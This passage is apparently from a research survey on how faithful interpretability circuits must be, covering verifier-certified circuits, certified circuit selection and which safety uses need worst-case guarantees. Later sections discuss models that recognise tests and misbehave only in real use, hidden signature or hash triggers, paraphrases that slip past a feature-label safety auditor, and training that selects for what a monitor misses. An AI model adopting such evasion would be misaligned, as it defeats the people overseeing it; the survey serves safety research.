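The new explanation implies a symmetry that makes the lead the same for every pair, so step 2 needs only one run of the idealised network. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair.

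Of the 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained, 45 had a guaranteed accuracy of at least 95%, and about half had 0%. They inspected the failures and found that many of these networks actually departed from the explanation, for instance because they lacked some of the neurons it required. The 55 networks without such defects had an average guaranteed accuracy of 91.7%.

One of the older explanations got 0% for all 100 networks, although the researchers who proposed it had supported it with interventions. Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network for which that explanation couldn't be true, and the results still favored it, so the interventions were weak evidence. A tight proof is much stronger evidence, but Wu and colleagues warn against reading too much into a failed proof. The older explanation does describe real properties of the networks, and their program may have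 made overly pessimistic assumptions about what the explanation left unspecified.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compared four kinds of interpretability method against criteria from the philosophy of science. They consider compact proofs promising because these take many of the criteria into account. (Jaburi also worked on the study of rearrangements.)

### Checking a circuit with a verifier

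For a compact proof, a person must find an explanation and turn it into a program. Hadad and colleagues, whose definitions of input-robust and patching-robust circuits appear in the first section, automate both the circuit search and the proof. They use a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in a given region produces a forbidden output.

In symbols, let $C(x\mid\alpha)$ be the circuit's output on $x$ when the ablated components have the activations $\alpha$, and let $Z$ be the region around the chosen images $x_1,\dots,x_k$. A circuit is input-robust if, for one fixed $\alpha$,

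$$\|C(z\mid\alpha)-M(z)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z\in Z$$

It is patching-robust if

$$\|C(x_j\mid\alpha)-M(x_j)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } x_j \text{ and every } \alpha\in H(Z)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the set of activations that images in $Z$ can produce in the ablated components.

Verifiers normally check one network at a time, but these conditions compare two, so Hadad and colleagues join the model and a copy of the circuit into a single network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same image, and the verifier checks whether their outputs can differ by more than $\delta$. For patching robustness, the circuit receives $x_j$, while the model receives any image $z$ from the region and passes its activations to the circuit's ablated components.

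Bounding the model's and circuit's outputs separately can overstate the gap between them, because it ignores that both receive the same input. Suppose the model computes $3x$ and the circuit computes $3x+0.1$, with $x$ between 0 and 1. The model's output lies between 0 and 3 and the circuit's between 0.1 and 3.1, so from these ranges alone, the gap could be as large as 3.1. A verifier that uses the same $x$ for both can prove that the gap is always 0.1.

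The verifier calculates bounds on the activations, layer by layer, for the whole region at once. If a ReLU neuron's input can be either positive or negative within the region, the bounds become loose, and the verifier may have to split the region and treat the cases separately. In the worst case, each such neuron doubles the number of cases, which is why certification takes so long.

### How often sampled circuits fail

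Hadad and colleagues search for circuits much as ACDC does, removing components one by one as long as the circuit still passes a test. In one version the test is a certificate from the verifier, and in the other it is a check on sampled images. They compared the two versions on small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). These are the results for input robustness, where size is the number of neurons for MNIST and of convolutional filters for the others:

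| Images | Sampled circuits that were robust | Size, sampled | Size, certified | Seconds, sampled | Seconds, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 | 2,971 |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 | 612 |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 | 180 |

Most of the sampled circuits failed, while the certified circuits were all robust by construction. The certified circuits were only 2% to 26% larger than the sampled ones, but on CIFAR-10, finding one took about 13,000 times as long.

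The failure rates may make the sampled circuits look worse than they are. The search keeps removing components as long as the gap on the sampled images stays within the tolerance, so it tends to end with a circuit close to that limit. A slightly different image can then push the gap just over the limit, and the verdict is "not robust" whether the excess is small or large. Finding circuits with a stricter tolerance and then testing them with the original one could distinguish the two cases.

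For patching robustness, the comparison was with circuits that had passed the test under zero or mean ablation:

| Images | Robust, zero ablation | Robust, mean ablation | Size, zero | Size, mean | Size, certified | Seconds, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1 | 64.1 | 65.6 | 5,409 |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0 | 19.2 | 17.0 | 715 |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2,907 |
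| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 176 |

Mean ablation was no safer than zero ablation overall. On MNIST, the certified circuits were smaller than the others, so the guarantee doesn't always require extra components.

Each certificate covers every image in its region, but the region is small. A certificate for images close to a particular handwritten 7 does not apply to a 7 in someone else's handwriting. The circuit can also stay within the tolerance and still give a different answer from the model when the model's top two scores are nearly equal.

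None of these experiments involved a language model. Hadad and colleagues say that verifiers can handle moderately large image networks but still struggle with transformers. Text also has no obvious equivalent of slightly brightening a pixel, since changing a single token can change the meaning of a sentence.

### Finding the smallest circuit

Removing components one by one can leave a circuit that is much larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network whose inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1. Its six components compute

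$$x_2,\quad x_1,\quad x_1,\quad x_1\oplus x_2,\quad x_1\oplus x_2,\quad 0$$

where $\oplus$ is the XOR function. The network combines all six with XOR. Equal values cancel, so the output is always $x_2$. With zero ablation, the first component alone is a perfectly faithful circuit. A search that removes one component at a time can discard the last one, which is always 0, but then it gets stuck, because removing any one of the other five changes the output.

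This couldn't happen if faithfulness were monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful. In the example, the first component is faithful on its own but not together with the second. Hadad and colleagues prove that when faithfulness requires both kinds of robustness, it is monotonic under two conditions. The region for the ablated components must contain the region for the inputs, and any mixture of activations from different inputs must be a possible set of activations. Adding a component to the circuit then only gives it a value that the certificate already allowed while the component was ablated. Under these conditions, the one-by-one search ends with a circuit that contains no smaller faithful circuit.

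The requirement about mixtures makes the test stricter. In the example, the second and third components always have the same value, but a mixture could change the output by setting one to 1 and the other to 0. The first component would then no longer be faithful on its own, and the smallest faithful circuit would have five components. So the search no longer stops too early, but only because the stricter test rules out the one-component circuit it missed.

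Even then, a different circuit elsewhere in the network might be smaller. Checking every candidate is infeasible, because a network with only 30 components has more than a billion possible circuits. Hadad and colleagues instead look for small groups of components that can't all be ablated without breaking faithfulness. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each group, so the size of the smallest set that does so is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. Finding this set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, though modern solvers can often find it. In some runs, the circuit from the one-by-one search matched the lower bound, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists.

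Hadad and colleagues cite *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), among several works on why explanations with formal guarantees are often computationally intractable. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham also introduced a more modest goal, the quasi-minimal circuit, which has to contain at least one component that it can't do without. A binary search can find one with very few tests. For a graph with as many edges as GPT-2 small's, the number of tests would be roughly:

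| Goal | Tests for 32,491 edges |
|---|---|
| At least one edge is indispensable | 15 |
| Try to remove each edge once | 32,491 |
| Repeat until no single edge can go | Up to 528 million |

The goal that requires the fewest tests is also the weakest, since thousands of the remaining edges could still be superfluous. These figures also exclude the time each test takes, and even one test may take far too long if it must produce a certificate over a continuous region.

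### A certificate for the choice of components

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, also offer a provable guarantee, and they apply it to much larger networks, including GPT-2 small. Their guarantee concerns how the choice of components depends on the dataset. The procedure can use any existing method for finding circuits:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability $p$, such as 60%.
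2. Run the method on the remaining examples.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and record how often the method includes each component.
4. Keep a component if its inclusion rate is reliably above a threshold $\tau$, such as 95%. Certify it as excluded if the method leaves it out equally consistently. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

The certificate says that the decisions in step 4 remain the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to $r$ examples, where

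$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. To see where this comes from, suppose two datasets differ in $r$ examples. With probability $p^r$, step 1 deletes all of them, and the method then sees the same data in both cases. The inclusion rate can therefore differ by at most $1-p^r$. A rate above $\tau$ stays above one half if $p^r\ge1.5-\tau$, and solving for $r$ gives the formula.

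This reasoning shows that a certified component keeps a majority of the votes. Anani and colleagues also claim that it would still pass the threshold $\tau$, which seems too strong. Suppose a method includes a neuron unless the dataset contains one particular photograph. Without the photograph, the inclusion rate is 100%. Adding it lowers the rate to 60%, the probability that step 1 deletes the photograph. The neuron still has a majority, but with a threshold of 95% the procedure would now abstain.

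Anani and colleagues use values of 60% and 95% for images, and with these values the certificate covers a change to just one example. They report certificates for up to 59 changes with larger datasets. By the formula, covering 59 changes requires deleting more than 98.8% of the examples in each run, whatever the threshold.

Hadad and colleagues certify that a given circuit stays close to the model. Anani and colleagues instead certify that the search would choose the same components again, which doesn't establish whether the circuit matches the model on any input. A method that ignored the data and always returned the same ten neurons would still get a perfect certificate. Certifying the search is much easier for a large model because it requires no verifier. With stored intermediate results, 1,000 repetitions took only about 2.4 times as long as a single ordinary search.

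Stability is still useful. Searches on two halves of the same dataset can return quite different circuits, as Rai and colleagues found, and certification leaves out components whose selection depends on such differences. Anani and colleagues found circuits for individual classes of image in the network ResNet-101, using ordinary photographs from the ImageNet collection. They then tested the circuits on other kinds of images:

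| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% | 98% |

The certified circuits did best on every set and were also smaller than the ordinary ones. But these figures measure the circuits' accuracy, not their agreement with the model. On ImageNet-A, the circuits are right on 94% of images and the full model on 7%, so they must disagree on at least 87%. The circuits are therefore very unfaithful descriptions of what the model does with these images.

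The accuracies are also easier to achieve than they look. Each circuit represents one class and is tested only on images of that class, so a circuit that always predicted "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. Removing the components that recognise other classes may therefore account for much of the improvement over the full model.

On language tasks, Anani and colleagues again report accuracy. For GPT-2 small's greater-than task with shifted prompts, the certified circuit used 0.8% of the edges and the ordinary one used 4%. Both circuits and the full model were always right, so the circuits chose a correct answer whenever the model did. On a harder version of IOI with shifted prompts, the certified circuit was right 91% of the time and the full model 79%, so they disagreed on at least 12% of the prompts.

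## Which safety uses need the worst-case standard

Whether a circuit's disagreements with its model matter depends on what the circuit is used for. The image circuits of Anani and colleagues, for example, correctly classified most of the ImageNet-A photographs that the full network got wrong. That disagreement is acceptable to a researcher who wants to know which components help the network recognise crocodiles, but not to one who wants to know when the network will miss a crocodile.

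The right standard depends mostly on who or what will choose the inputs, and on how much damage a single wrong prediction can do.

### Describing a model and comparing methods

A researcher who wants to describe how GPT-2 small usually finds the indirect object needs an average, the distribution of prompts it was taken over, and some measure of the spread. Nobody is choosing prompts to make her description fail, and if it is wrong about a few of them, she can publish a correction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating this kind of work as statistical inference, in which the researcher states which explanations she is considering, tests them on queries from a stated distribution, and reports how uncertain the result is. If several explanations fit equally well, she reports all of them.

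In that case, a stricter tolerance wouldn't help her, but better queries might, such as the intervention that separated programs A and B.

An explanation that only has to suggest ideas can be even less accurate. The technical write-up of NLAs, an interpretability technique from Anthropic, recommends them for generating hypotheses. The post *Interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* contrasts this with "load-bearing" uses, which leave no room for error. People trust complicated systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because they can check the predictions. The post argues that there is no ground truth to check against for the highest-stakes questions about a model's internals.

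Comparing discovery methods requires a score that ranks them reliably, not a worst-case guarantee. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin) audits a standard set of scores for sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features. The paper tests how much each score varies when only the random seed changes, whether it agrees with the truth on synthetic examples, and whether it can distinguish autoencoders from different stages of training. Two of the scores failed more than one check at their usual settings.

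A maximum would probably do worse on the first check, because a single input determines it. It is still worth reporting alongside the average, since a method can get a good average while leaving out a mechanism the model rarely uses.

### Editing a behaviour

If engineers can test an edited model directly, they may not need a faithful explanation. The evidence for such an edit is the average change in behaviour on representative inputs. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, in Claude Sonnet. Simple steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations, worked better there than more complex methods. The interpretability team Nanda leads at Google DeepMind now prefers problems where it can measure success on current models to the pursuit of complete understanding.

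That evidence is much weaker if something will later optimise against the edit. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a reward model, which scores another model's outputs during training. Suppose engineers use a circuit to find and remove an unwanted preference in the reward model. If the circuit left out a component that expresses the same preference on a few unusual outputs, those outputs still get high scores. The other model is trained to get high scores, so it may learn to produce those outputs.

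A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose the edit fails on one output in 10,000, and each of these outputs scores higher than any other. A system then generates several random candidates and returns the one with the highest score:

| Candidates | Chance of returning an output on which the edit fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

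Training has an effect in the same direction as choosing among random candidates, though the two processes differ. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso concede that their example is speculative until somebody builds a safety measure on circuits. If somebody does, the edit has to work on every output the optimiser can reach. The circuit must also correctly predict the effects of interventions, for the reasons given in the section on mechanisms.

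### Predicting failures

An average over all inputs is the wrong average for predicting a model's mistakes. GPT-2 small gets so few IOI prompts wrong that an overall average would guarantee 90% agreement on its mistakes only if the circuit disagreed with the model on at most about 0.09% of all prompts. It is much easier to collect the mistakes and measure agreement on them, as Zhang, Geng and colleagues did.

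This is still an average-case standard, but over a different distribution. It requires known failures, though, and an explanation would be most valuable for failures that nobody has seen yet.

An average-case explanation can sometimes be good enough to predict new failures. The nested-list circuit of Gao and colleagues did so, although it wasn't fully faithful. But to conclude that no other failures exist, a researcher needs an explanation that is right about all the inputs she hasn't tried.

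### Certifying that a model won't cause harm

A developer needs that conclusion to certify a model. *Safety Cases* (2024) borrows from other industries the idea of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Because the argument only has to show that harm is unlikely in that setting, it doesn't require certainty about every conceivable input.

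However, the tolerance may have to be very small. At one failure per million inputs, a billion uses produce about 1,000 failures. Suppose a model makes a minor mistake, with a harm of 1, on 1% of inputs, and a disastrous one, with a harm of 10 million, on one input in a million. The expected harm per use is then 0.01 from minor mistakes and 10 from disastrous ones, or 99.9% of the total. Yet a test on 1,000 random inputs has a 99.9% chance of including no disastrous inputs. If a circuit has a KL divergence of 5 on each disastrous input, these inputs add only 0.000005 to its mean KL divergence.

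Strictly, this argues for weighting errors by the harm they do, and an average can include those weights. With the right weights and the right distribution of inputs, the expected harm would be enough for most decisions. But the distribution is hard to know, and someone may be trying to change it.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler described a Redwood Research project he led that tried to reach very low failure rates. He had hoped for "many nines of reliability", as in 99.999%. A language model added one sentence to pieces of fan fiction, and a classifier was meant to reject any sentence that introduced a new injury. People wrote stories to fool the classifier, another language model paraphrased them to produce more, and the team trained the classifier on the ones that got through. This adversarial training didn't measurably reduce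 failures on ordinary stories. It helped against the kinds of attack used in training, but Ziegler thought other kinds would probably still work.

### Attackers choose the inputs

An attacker needs only one input that works, and can then reuse it. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, can only be found by trial. He hopes that looking inside the model might make it possible to block all of them systematically. That goal needs the worst-case standard, because an explanation that is right about 99% of jailbreaks still leaves attackers the other 1% to use.

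Attackers can also target the explanation itself. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes a safety auditor who decides whether to block a request by reading the labels of the features it activates. In the paper's example, the labels first refer to cultivating a pathogen, so the auditor blocks the request. After the request is slightly paraphrased, the labels refer to workplace culture, and the auditor allows it.

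Ladner and Althoff measured how many of the 20 most active features stay in the top 20 after a paraphrase, using sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five families of language model. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, replacing one word with a synonym gave an average Jaccard index of 0.37, or about 11 shared features out of 20. When another language model rewrote the whole sentence, the index fell to 0.13, or about 5 shared features. Gemma 2 2B's sparse autoencoders were more stable, with an index of 0.78 for synonyms and 0.54 for rewrites. These figures come from the paraphrases they tried, so a better attack could lower them further.

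A faithful explanation should change when the model's computation does, so a change of features isn't always an error. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the one-word paraphrases. Whether or not the explanation is wrong, the auditor's decision depends on wording that the attacker controls. A more faithful autoencoder would solve this problem only if the model's own representation of the request were stable.

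### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves differently under test can have the same effect as an attacker. Nanda writes in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that models can already tell when someone is evaluating them. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its failures lie outside the distribution on which researchers measured its behaviour and the faithfulness of their circuits.

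Suppose a model recognises 999 out of 1,000 tests as tests, behaves well on those, and does something harmful whenever it believes the situation is real. Its failure rate in testing is 0.1%. If it never mistakes real use for a test, its failure rate in real use is 100%. Inputs that look real to the model are 1,000 times as common in real use as in testing, so the bound from the section on causal abstraction multiplies the failure rate by 1,000. This gives an upper limit of 100%, which guarantees nothing. A run of 1,000 tests also has a 37% chance of showing no failures. A circuit search on the same tests could easily discard the components that produce the harmful behaviour, because ablating them barely changes the average result.

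Ziegler told AXRP that a model with hidden aims could fail at random instead of waiting for an obvious sign that testing is over. Its failures could be so rare that testers would probably see none, but frequent enough that one would eventually occur in wide use. His interviewer, Filan, suggested that the model might steer events towards a situation it had never encountered in training and misbehave only there. Ziegler replied that such steering would already be unacceptable behaviour, and that the model's overseer should be able to catch it.

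### Hidden triggers

Someone who trains a model could also build in a trigger deliberately. The paper on the fan-fiction project describes a hypothetical model that misbehaves whenever the SHA-256 hash of its input begins with 80 zero bits. A hash function turns any text into a string of bits that looks random, so the only known way to find a matching text is to try texts one after another. According to the paper, such inputs are too rare to find by brute force but common enough to turn up in a large deployment.

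With 80 bits, the second part is too pessimistic. Only one input in about $10^{24}$ would match, so a billion uses a day would produce an accidental match about once in three trillion years. With 40 bits, about one input in a trillion would match, so a billion uses a day would produce an accidental match about every three years, but a million random tests would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of finding one. Anyone who knew the rule could quickly find a matching text by computing hashes, without running the model.

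Cryptography allows a more general version. A digital signature is easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to forge without a secret key. If a model misbehaves only on inputs with a valid signature, the holder of the key can cause the misbehavior at will. Nobody else can find such an input with any realistic amount of testing, even if they know how the trigger works.

The components that check the signature are still somewhere in the weights, which is a good argument for looking inside the model, but also an argument against judging circuits only by an average-case standard. Ablating those components leaves the output unchanged on every input that a tester can produce, so a circuit without them gets a perfect score. The worst-case claim that this circuit is faithful on all inputs would be false, but nobody could refute it by sampling.

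### The price of never being wrong

These arguments describe what a safeguard would ideally provide. People who object to the worst-case standard mostly doubt that interpretability can provide it. If a part that an explanation omits ever affects the output, the explanation is wrong on some input, and the only circuit sure to avoid this is the whole model. Allowing some error and restricting the domain make the standard less extreme, as in the gas law example, but an attacker can use inputs outside the domain.

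In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda argues that neither interpretability nor tests of outward behaviour can provide highly reliable safeguards against deceptive AI. He used to see interpretability as a path to such safeguards, because a deceptive AI can easily say what people want to hear but faking its internal processes would be much harder. To rule out a hidden mechanism for deception, researchers would have to know that they hadn't missed it, and it is unclear whether that requires understanding 90% of the model or 99.99%. His rough definition of high reliability is a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. For systems far more capable than people, he doubts that human researchers will reach that level by any method, although he says he isn't very confident and makes an exception for breakthroughs by automated researchers.

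A commenter suggested that 99.9% might be enough, because people could run only the part they understand and leave out the remaining 0.1%, along with any deception in it. The explanation would then replace the model, so it would need to behave well and still be useful, but whether it agreed with the model would no longer matter for safety.

Another commenter replied that, as far as they knew, no explanation accounts for more than 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it addresses. A further reply warned that the exact values of a feature's activations might carry information missing from its label, and that thousands of individually sensible rules could combine into something unexpected. The nonsense circuit from the section on mechanisms is a small example of such a combination.

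### What current proofs cover

Proofs could answer some of these doubts, but they don't yet reach frontier models. Ladner and Althoff have gone further with language models than the work on image networks described earlier. For a single layer, their verifier bounds the largest difference between the MLP and the transcoder that stands in for it:

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(h)-\mathrm{TC}(h)\|_\infty\le\delta\quad\text{for every } h\in\mathcal{H}$$

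Here $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest difference in any coordinate, and $\mathcal{H}$ is a continuous region around the activations that a sentence and its paraphrases produce. For a sparse autoencoder, the layer's activations replace the MLP's output. With ordinary training, the gap was substantial in every layer of GPT-2 and grew in later layers. Attacks also found larger differences in later layers, so loose proofs alone don't explain the increase. Including the verifier's bound in a sparse autoencoder's training objective reduced the certified gap by about 90%.

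Even after this training, the verifier could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the 20 most active features under a paraphrase. Ladner and Althoff build the region separately for each layer from sampled activations, because verifiers can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model. To join the layers into one proof, every possible output of one layer must lie inside the region certified for the next. For the layer-6 autoencoder, the regions are still about five times too small.

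Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose a research agenda based on renormalisation, a set of methods from physics for discarding fine detail while keeping large-scale behaviour. They want to prove that whatever an explanation discards can change a chosen quantity by at most $\epsilon$, even if the change is rare and potentially catastrophic. For now, they expect strict proofs only in toy models and under restricted conditions. They think a probabilistic guarantee is more achievable, and it would be closer to a tail standard.

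### Several imperfect safeguards

Nanda's alternative is to combine interpretability with other safeguards, such as having another model read the system's written reasoning, or setting traps that tempt it to reveal its intentions. In an interview with Wiblin, he described the aim as picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time. Taken literally, that means catching about 81% of them and missing 19%. If a second safeguard misses 10% and the two fail independently, both miss 1.9%. If the second fails only where the first does, both miss 10%, so interpretability adds nothing to the second safeguard.

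An average-case explanation can therefore be useful if its failures are unrelated to those of the other safeguards, and Nanda gives this as one reason to keep interpretability among them. But the 1.9% figure applies only if nobody is looking for inputs on which both fail, since an attacker who finds one can use it every time.

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* applies a similar distinction to training. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, does not select for harm, so the risk depends on how common dangerous models are among those it could produce, not on whether any exist. Similarly, ordinary users encounter a circuit's failures only by chance, so what matters to them is how frequent those failures are. This reasoning fails for gradient descent if developers train a model until their monitor stops flagging it, because training then selects for whatever the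 monitor misses.

### Standards between the average and the worst case

Developers can ask for more than an average without demanding agreement on every input. Each of these standards would justify a different kind of reliance:

| Standard | What it would justify | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tail standard: serious errors on at most a share $q$ of inputs | Relying on the explanation for $N$ uses if about $qN$ serious errors are acceptable | Someone selects the inputs, or the distribution changes |
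| Bound over a set of distributions | The same, for any users or attackers whose inputs follow a distribution in the set | The inputs follow some other distribution |
| One-sided bound on harmful outputs | Accepting the inputs for which the bound rules out harm | The definition of harm leaves something out |

A tail standard matches the wording of a safety case quite closely, but random testing supports it only for failure rates that someone can afford to sample. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* looks for ways to estimate much smaller rates without finding a single bad input. Its example is an AI engineering assistant $M$ that might, very rarely, suggest something catastrophic. A second program, the catastrophe detector $C$, outputs 1 if a suggestion would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. The goal is to estimate

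$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big(C(M(x))=1\big)$$

for a distribution $D$ of project descriptions. One method starts with a description of how the inputs vary, such as their averages and the correlations between them. It calculates how the first layer would transform that description, then the second, and so on until it reaches the detector's output.

Knowledge of the mechanism could help with such estimates. Suppose the detector goes off only if 20 features are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. The probability is $(1/100)^{20}=10^{-40}$ if the features are independent, but 1% if they always occur together. The estimate is only as reliable as the evidence about how the features are related, and an adversary might look for inputs that activate all of them. The Alignment Research Center reports that its methods had not yet done better than importance sampling, which tests suspicious inputs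 more often than they naturally occur and corrects for this in the calculation.

It also identifies a problem with learning the features from averages. A feature for lethality might be very informative about catastrophes but almost useless for describing ordinary activations. A method that minimises the average error, even a mean KL divergence, may then not learn the feature, because doing so would barely reduce that average. The center regards finding a better objective as one of the main open questions.

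Estimates of this kind might still expose a deceptive model. Even a model that is very good at recognising tests should occasionally fail to recognise one. The Alignment Research Center argues that such a model would therefore act catastrophically far more often than a benign model, which is unlikely to carry out a complicated harmful plan by accident. An estimate could be wrong by a large factor and still distinguish the two.

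A bound over a set of distributions covers some attacks. The center suggests treating a red team, a group that tries to make the model fail, as a process that generates inputs with certain probabilities, and asking how likely it is to find a failure even if it hasn't found one yet. Suppose the failure rate for ordinary users is one in a million, and no attacker in the set can make any input more than 10,000 times as likely as it is in ordinary use. The failure rate under attack is then at most 1%. The bound is useless against an attacker who already has an input that causes a failure and can submit it at will.

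A one-sided bound keeps the "for every input" but applies it to harm alone. Let $h(x)$ be a score for how harmful the model's output is, $s(x)$ the score that the explanation predicts, and $\epsilon$ the most that the unexplained parts can add. The claim is

$$h(x)\le s(x)+\epsilon\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in the domain}$$

Suppose an output counts as harmful if its score is 10 or higher, and $\epsilon$ is 3. If the explanation predicts 6, the true score is at most 9, so the output is safe. If it predicts 8, the output may well be safe, but the true score could be as high as 11, so the developer can refuse the request or send it to another safeguard. A prediction of 6 when the true score is 1 would violate a two-sided standard with the same tolerance, but it does no damage here because the output is still correctly judged safe.

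An explanation that predicts the maximum score for every input also satisfies this bound, but it is useless. Redwood's filter could likewise have achieved perfect safety by rejecting every sentence, so the team also measured whether filtering made the stories worse. The corresponding measure for a one-sided bound is the share of ordinary inputs it marks as safe.

The bound also depends on having a usable definition of harm. The Alignment Research Center says that it doesn't yet know how to build a detector that has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe and is almost never triggered by a useful model. Redwood needed people to judge the examples even when the harm was injuries in fan fiction. If the harm is that a model reveals a particular password, a short program can recognise it, and only the proof is difficult. A proof about "large-scale harm" would cover only the harms that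 the detector recognises.
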